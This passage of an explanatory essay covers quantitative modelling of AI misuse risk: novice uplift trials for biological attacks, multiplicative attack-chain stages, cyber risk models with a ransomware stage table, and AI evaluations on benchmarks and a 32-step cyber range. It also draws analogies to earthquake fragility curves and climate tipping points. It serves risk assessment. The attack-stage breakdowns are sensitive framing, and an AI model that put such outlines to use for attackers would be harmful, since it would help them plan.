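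The relative gain is further from the evidence. An increase from 1% to 11% is elevenfold, while the trial's pooled estimate for a typical task was 1.42-fold, with an upper limit of 2.62. If laboratory success rose by those factors in all three of Righetti's groups and intent stayed the same, the annual risk would be 0.23% or 0.42%. The trial found no gain when it measured a three-task sequence directly, although gains of 1.42-fold on each task could compound to 2.9-fold over three tasks.

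The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* reports that most forecasters who saw these results only slightly lowered their forecasts of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028. They also predicted that such an outbreak would be twice as likely if a repeat of the trial found a fivefold uplift.

Righetti's model gives almost the same result. A fivefold increase in laboratory success for everyone except the PhDs, with intent unchanged, multiplies its estimate of annual risk by 2.05. The risk rises by much less than fivefold because most of the original risk comes from people who needed little help. The match may be partly luck, but it suggests that the forecasters and the model treat novices similarly. Assuming that risk rises in proportion to novice uplift would give a much higher ceiling.

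### How the other steps limit the risk

The attack chain that Anterola and colleagues use for biology has six stages, from planning to evading detection. They define each stage's probability on the assumption that the attacker has completed all the earlier ones, so the chance that an attempt succeeds is exactly

P = p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄ × p₅ × p₆

Multiplying P by the number of attempts a year and the harm per success gives the expected harm.

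If AI helps with only some of the stages, P can never exceed the product of the success probabilities at the other stages. Suppose, in an invented example, that attackers have a 50% chance at each of three stages that depend mainly on information, and that their chances at the three remaining stages multiply to 1%. An attempt then succeeds 0.125% of the time. An AI system that made success certain at the first three stages would raise this eightfold, to 1%, but could not raise it further.

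The product of the stage probabilities also reaches 50% at a higher index value than the individual probabilities do. If the chance of success at each of the three informational stages follows the same logistic curve, each is 50% at the midpoint and their product is 12.5%. The product reaches 50% only when each stage reaches 79%, which is six points further along the index with the invented running example's slope of 0.22. An expert who correctly estimates the midpoint for one stage would therefore give a midpoint that is too low for the whole attack.

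Several things weaken this reassurance. Anterola and colleagues point out that attackers can sometimes choose between routes. If any one of several routes is enough, the chance of completing the stage is

1 − (1 − r₁)(1 − r₂)(1 − r₃)…

where each r is the chance of success by one route. Three independent routes with a 10% chance each give 27%. A modeller who enters 10% for that stage makes the whole attack look almost three times less likely to succeed than it is.

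Differences in skill have a similar effect. If half the attackers have a 90% chance at each of two stages and the other half have 10%, then 41% of attackers complete both, because the same people tend to succeed twice. Multiplying the average chance at each stage, 50%, would give only 25%. Anterola and colleagues therefore estimate the probabilities separately for each type of attacker, as Righetti does with his three groups.

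The limit also applies only to each attempt. If AI persuades more people to try, the expected number of successes rises even if P does not. The hard stages may get easier too. Anterola and colleagues describe AI tools for biological design and systems that guide or automate laboratory work, which could let people use information to solve problems that now require manual skill. They consider the present obstacles real but temporary, and want evaluators to monitor them.

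Their paper gives no numerical estimate for biology. For a common industry threshold, they propose simulating the whole chain of stages and requiring safeguards when AI multiplies the chance of success by more than a set factor, such as two. The increase would have to come from the bottleneck stages, since models already do very well at the informational ones. Nobody has yet published the stage-by-stage estimates that the simulation needs.

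### Is the evidence too thin?

Critics doubt that anyone should put numbers on this risk. Righetti cites Peppin and colleagues (2024) among those who regard discussion of AI-assisted bioterrorism as speculative. Experiments give the sceptics some support. Anterola and colleagues describe a controlled exercise by the research organisation RAND, in which access to a language model made no statistically significant difference to the viability of teams' attack plans. They also report that the uplift in Anthropic's own trials rose from 1.82 for Claude Opus 4 to 1.97 for Claude Opus 4.5, and that Anthropic then judged Opus 4.6 slightly less helpful. Without confidence intervals, these differences are weak evidence that uplift changed between models.

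Anterola and colleagues concede that no data on outcomes can correct their estimates for biology, so they call these probabilities structured expert priors. Cybersecurity researchers can compare their models with thousands of recorded attacks, but in biology the number of sophisticated attempts is close to zero, nobody has observed a complete success, and the harm is hypothetical.

The usual reply is that a serious risk would also produce a quiet history. Terrorist attacks with biological agents killed nine people between 1970 and 2019, according to a count that Righetti cites. If the annual risk of an epidemic caused by a lone attacker had been 0.15% throughout, the chance of fifty years without one would have been 93%. At 1% a year, it would have been 61%. The record therefore favours the lower figure by only about three to two, and it provides no evidence about the ceiling, because almost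 all of it predates capable AI systems. Future quiet years will be similarly uninformative, since the chance of ten years without an epidemic would be 97% at an annual risk of 0.3% and 86% at 1.5%.

This reply shows that the risk could be real, but the same reply could be made about a risk that does not exist. Experiments are more informative, and so far they have contradicted expectations in both directions. AI matched virologists on a test years earlier than experts predicted, but far fewer novices succeeded with AI in the laboratory trial than its planners expected. Both results count against using test scores to set the ceiling, but they do not show that the ceiling will stay low, since newer models may close the gap between answering questions and helping someone do the work.

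Righetti defends the model by arguing that companies and governments have to decide on safeguards anyway, and that with an explicit model they can at least see which assumption they disagree about. This is a good argument for publishing the parameters, but a weaker one for relying on the final number. His 90% range for the annual risk with AI coaching runs from 0.15% to 13%, and the lower end equals his central estimate without AI.

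Better evaluations would narrow only part of that range. A larger uplift trial could show whether novices' laboratory success has risen by one point or by ten, but not how many people want to start an epidemic. Righetti's estimate of that number for PhDs spans a factor of 100, and he suggests that government agencies with access to private information may be able to narrow it.

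## Applications to cyberattack and other tail risks

Cyberattacks, unlike biological attacks, are common enough to show whether a capability score can support a useful risk estimate. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett et al., December 2025) sets out a general method for making such estimates. A companion report, *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks et al., 2025), applies the method to nine kinds of attack.

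### Six steps from a scenario to a yearly loss

The first step is to choose scenarios, each combining a type of attacker, a target and a method of attack. The cyber categories allow about 560 combinations, and the researchers kept nine that were plausible, mostly had historical precedents, and looked likely to benefit from AI. The nine scenarios range from an amateur redirecting invoices to a state stealing missile designs.

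In step two, the modeller divides each scenario into four factors:

expected yearly loss = attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success

The chance of success is itself a product of conditional probabilities, as in the biological attack chain. The stages come from MITRE ATT&CK, a standard catalogue of attackers' tactics.

Step three sets a baseline without AI. In the researchers' most fully documented scenario, criminal groups of about ten people attack companies with 75 to 250 employees. They enter through a flaw in software exposed to the internet, copy the company's data, encrypt its systems and demand a ransom. The table gives the baseline chances for the stages that can fail.

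| Stage | Low (5th percentile) | Most likely | High (95th percentile) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Break in | 25% | 60% | 90% |
| Run malicious code | 20% | 50% | 90% |
| Gain administrator rights | 25% | 70% | 90% |
| Map the network | 70% | 85% | 95% |
| Spread to other machines | 50% | 65% | 80% |
| Gather data | 75% | 90% | 95% |
| Keep control from outside | 80% | 90% | 100% |
| Copy the data out | 70% | 85% | 90% |
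| Encrypt the systems | 60% | 80% | 90% |
| Get the ransom paid | 15% | 30% | 50% |

Multiplying the most likely values gives a 6.4% chance of completing the technical attack and a 1.9% chance of being paid. The researchers estimate that 10 such groups each make 200 attempts a year, which implies about 128 technically successful attacks and 38 ransoms a year.

The two quantities are much less certain than the probabilities. To get 10 groups, the researchers assumed that 700 criminals and gangs rented ransomware from larger operators, and that 200 of these were groups of the right size. They then assumed that 40% of those groups attacked companies of this size, that 40% of those attackers both stole and encrypted data, and that 29% of those that did both broke in through software flaws. Their range is 1 to 40 groups.

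The three estimates of the number of attempts were 150, based on the hours such an attack takes; 350, based on known successes; and 400, based on how often a group would need to be paid to stay together. The last two assume a 10% chance of technical success. Using the 6.4% from the table instead would raise the 350 to about 550.

Steps four and five add AI to the model, using a benchmark and a panel of experts. Step six is a Monte Carlo simulation, which repeats the calculation many times with randomly drawn inputs. In each run, the simulation picks one expert, draws a value for every factor from that expert's stated range, and multiplies the values. Using one expert per run keeps each person's answers together and preserves the disagreement between experts. The spread of results supports claims such as "we are 90% confident that the expected annual damage exceeds $1 billion".

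That claim concerns the average loss and doesn't cover the worst year. Murray and colleagues warn that their method probably underestimates the total loss when rare, enormous losses make up much of the average, and recommend modelling those losses separately. They also treat the number of attackers and the chance of success as unrelated, although more people would presumably try an attack if it became easier.

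### Where the benchmark score enters

Touzet and colleagues describe capability scores as inputs to a risk model rather than its output. The score enters at step five of the method, when experts estimate each factor at about five levels of benchmark difficulty, as they did in the earlier workshop by Murray and colleagues. The cyber models use Cybench, the set of hacking exercises used in that workshop, and BountyBench, a set of real software flaws.

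The mapping is therefore a series of points that a modeller can interpolate between, rather than a logistic curve. The experts' reasoning suggests that no single shape would suit every stage. For breaking in, they expected little change on the easier tasks, then a jump, then a plateau near 100% success. A logistic curve with a floor of 60% would describe that well. They expected a smoother rise for running malicious code and a slight, roughly linear rise for gaining administrator rights.

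The researchers did not ask experts how AI would affect the four stages with a baseline of 85% or more. With those stages held at their most likely values, the mapping limits the probability of technical success to 59%, even if AI makes all the other stages certain.

Placing a real AI model on the scale is also imprecise. Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved about 20 of Cybench's 42 tasks, counting the five it did not attempt as failures. The researchers assumed that the solved tasks were the 20 easiest, which puts the model at a task that took the fastest human team 45 minutes. The calculation that uses the human experts' list places the model at 11 minutes, because that is the nearest easier task on the list. A longer list used elsewhere in the study includes a 43-minute task, so the calculation there places the model at 43 minutes.

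On BountyBench, OpenAI's o3 solved five tasks, which rank 3rd, 5th, 29th, 35th and 41st in difficulty. The researchers added up these ranks and found that a model solving every task up to the 14th would have a similar total. But o3 solved only two of the first 14 tasks, along with three much harder ones. The experts' answers therefore apply to a model that can solve every task up to a certain difficulty, which o3 could not do.

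### What the nine cyber models found

In seven of the nine scenarios, the estimated risk was higher with the AI systems of late 2025 than without AI. It was higher still with a hypothetical system that could solve every task in both benchmarks. The largest increase with existing systems was in phishing by amateurs. No single factor accounted for the increases across all scenarios, and the number of attempts per attacker was never the largest contributor.

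Human experts supplied the estimates for only one scenario, the ransomware attack on smaller companies. Nine of the 43 people the researchers approached took part, and each had to make 50 estimates. For the other scenarios, the researchers used Claude Sonnet 4.5, prompted to answer as five different security specialists.

In the ransomware scenario, which both human experts and Claude assessed, Claude's probabilities were within 6% of the experts' on average, but its estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70% lower. Because these gaps multiply, the experts' estimates of the total increase in risk were sometimes more than ten times Claude's. Eight of the nine results rest on Claude's estimates, so those eight may well be too low. Claude also sometimes gave a lower risk for a harder task, which should be impossible when the ability to do the harder task implies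 the ability to do all the easier ones.

The two scenarios in which AI appeared to reduce risk, state espionage and ransomware against large companies, are probably in part a statistical accident. Claude's explanations did mention that unreliable tools could slow skilled attackers down. But its ranges were also narrower and more symmetrical than the baseline ranges, and this alone lowers an average. For quantities, the researchers used a distribution with mean

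(a + 4m + b) / 6

where m is the most likely value and a and b are the limits. In an invented case with a most likely value of 10 and limits of 0 and 60, the mean is 16.7. Limits of 5 and 15 give a mean of 10. The estimated number of attackers has fallen by 40%, although the best guess is the same.

Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact numbers for decisions. All the results assume that attackers have unrestricted access to the AI system and that defenders don't improve their methods. A developer with effective safeguards would therefore need to multiply the estimates by the chance that an attacker gets past those safeguards.

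One small experiment supports the baselines. The researchers secretly falsified three of twelve probabilities, and the reasons given for them, before sending all twelve to an expert reviewer, who objected to all three. This suggests that the reviewer did check the estimates, though the experiment involved only one person.

### Ten attempts at a 32-step attack

Direct testing can replace some of this judgement. In 2026, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that evaluates AI models, reported results on a cyber range (a simulated computer network built for practice attacks). An AI model completed the full 32-step attack in 3 of 10 attempts, and a newer checkpoint (a later saved version) completed it in 6 of 10.

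| Result | Observed rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 3 of 10 | 30% | 7% to 65% |
| 6 of 10 | 60% | 26% to 88% |

These exact binomial intervals assume that the attempts are independent, and they overlap for most of their length. If the two versions were equally capable and had nine successes between them, a gap of three or more successes would occur 37% of the time. With a uniform prior on each success rate, there is a 90% probability that the newer version is better, but the size of the improvement remains very uncertain. Reliably distinguishing a true rate of 30% from one of 60% would take about 42 attempts with each version.

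The uncertainty is large on the log-odds scale that a logistic model uses, where the first interval spans 3.3. With the slope of 0.22 per point from the invented running example, this equals 15 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, or about a year of recent growth. Even so, a single success in ten attempts matters for a threshold because it shows that the system can carry out the attack under those conditions, which no number of written answers could show.

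A small improvement at each step can also double the success rate. If all 32 steps were equally hard and independent, a 30% chance of finishing would require 96.3% reliability per step, and a 60% chance would require 98.4%. Recording how far each attempt got would therefore provide more information than counting only completed attacks. However, the steps within an attempt are not independent, so ten attempts at 32 steps provide much less information than 320 separate trials.

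### What the record of real attacks can check

Evaluators can rebuild a simulated network and repeat an attack as often as their budget allows, which they can't do with the release of a pathogen. Cybercrime also steadily produces real outcomes. One of the counts that Murray and colleagues cite includes about 2,500 ransomware attacks in the first quarter of 2025. If attacks were independent, chance would move such a count by only about 2%, so a 10% quarterly rise would be easy to detect.

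Finding the cause of the rise would be harder. The criminals who rented the LockBit ransomware received an average payment of about $30,000 in 2024 and about $5,000 in 2025, after police had disrupted the operation. A fall that large could easily hide a doubling caused by AI. Murray and colleagues propose a cruder test, in which a model's estimates need revising if it predicts ten times the damage and the yearly figures don't change. That test could identify a badly wrong model, but it would not distinguish an increase of 20% from one of 50%.

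Records also leave out most failures, because victims often notice only the attacks that at least partly succeed and criminals don't publish their failed attempts. One source reports 493 million ransomware attempts in 2022. The researchers assume about 3,000 people were involved, which would mean more than 160,000 attempts each, so the source must be counting something much smaller than an attack, perhaps every email or scan. Without a usable number of attempts, researchers can use the records to check the total loss but not the chance of success at each stage.

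### Fragility curves for buildings

Earthquake engineers have a similar problem with far better data. A fragility curve gives the probability that a building will suffer at least a stated level of damage when the ground shakes with a given strength. The usual formula is

P(damage | x) = Φ(ln(x/θ) / β)

Here x is the strength of shaking, often measured as peak ground acceleration in units of gravity, g. The median θ is the shaking at which half the buildings reach that level of damage, and β measures how much the shaking needed to cause it varies among buildings. The formula is the probit curve on a logarithmic scale. With illustrative values of 0.5 g for θ and 0.5 for β, it gives an 8.3% chance of damage at 0.25 g and 92% at 1 g.

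*Derivation of vulnerability functions for European-type RC structures based on observational data* (Rossetto and Elnashai, 2003) bases its vulnerability curves for reinforced-concrete buildings on 99 damage surveys, which covered 19 earthquakes and about 340,000 buildings.

With so many buildings, an engineer can test a curve. In the illustrative case, if a town with 1,000 similar buildings shook at 0.25 g, about 83 of them should be damaged. If the buildings were independent, the count would usually fall between 66 and 100, so finding 120 would be strong evidence against the curve.

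The evidence is weaker than the figure of 340,000 buildings suggests, because all the buildings in a town share the same earthquake, the same local builders and often the same error in the estimated shaking. For those sources of error, the number of earthquakes, 19, matters more than the number of buildings. But the next earthquake will test the curve again, and engineers can correct it before the one after that.

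### Elicited probabilities for climate tipping points

Climate researchers who study tipping points have no such population. There is only one Greenland ice sheet, and nobody has watched it pass the temperature beyond which it would eventually melt away. Kriegler, Hall and colleagues (2009), in *Imprecise probability assessment of tipping points in the climate system*, therefore asked 43 scientists for probability ranges for changes to the Atlantic overturning circulation, the Greenland and West Antarctic ice sheets, the Amazon rainforest and the El Niño cycle.

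From the answers, Kriegler and colleagues derived lower bounds on the probability of triggering at least one of the five. The bound was 16% for warming of 2 to 4 °C above the level of 2000, and 56% for warming above 4 °C. If Tᵢ is the unknown threshold for change i, the probability in question is

P(at least one crossed at x) = P(min(T₁, …, T₅) ≤ x)

The study did not fit a logistic curve, but its two bounds are enough to draw one. Placing them at 3 °C and 5 °C, an arbitrary choice, gives a slope of 0.95 log-odds per degree and a midpoint of 4.75 °C. The curve looks like one fitted to data on damaged buildings, but its height represents what the scientists believed, so the 16% at 3 °C is not an observed frequency of tipping.

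Events will provide little evidence about whether the estimate is accurate. Suppose the world warms by 3 °C and researchers somehow establish that none of the five changes has begun. That outcome would be only 1.13 times as likely under a 5% forecast as under a 16% forecast. The scientists' physical reasoning can still be good or bad, and new measurements of the ice can improve it.

### Where cyber and biological risk fall

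Of the AI risks, ransomware against smaller companies is the most similar to earthquake damage, because it involves many attackers and many targets, each with its own threshold, and next year will bring thousands more attacks. A modeller could fit a curve to the outcomes if investigators recorded failed attempts and which AI tools the attackers had used. For now, experts must judge how a benchmark score relates to success against a real company.

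Other cyber scenarios are much closer to the tipping points. In one of the nine, a state cuts power to about a million Americans by opening circuit breakers at some 30 substations. Murray and colleagues cite precedents for parts of this attack, including a method of entry, an intrusion into energy companies and sabotage software used in Ukraine, but not for the whole attack. If nobody has attempted a kind of attack, its baseline is zero and stays zero when multiplied by any uplift, so the modeller has to estimate the absolute number of attempts without historical data. The thousands of ransomware cases are little help because the attackers, defences and motives are all different.

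Biological catastrophe is even closer to the tipping-point end, but its laboratory stage could be measured. Novices differ in how much help they need in the laboratory, just as buildings differ in how much shaking they can withstand, so large uplift trials of several AI systems could give a calibrated curve for that stage. There are almost no cases of the later stages, in which someone releases a pathogen and it spreads, so a catastrophe estimate that multiplies the probabilities of all the stages would still depend mostly on subjective belief.
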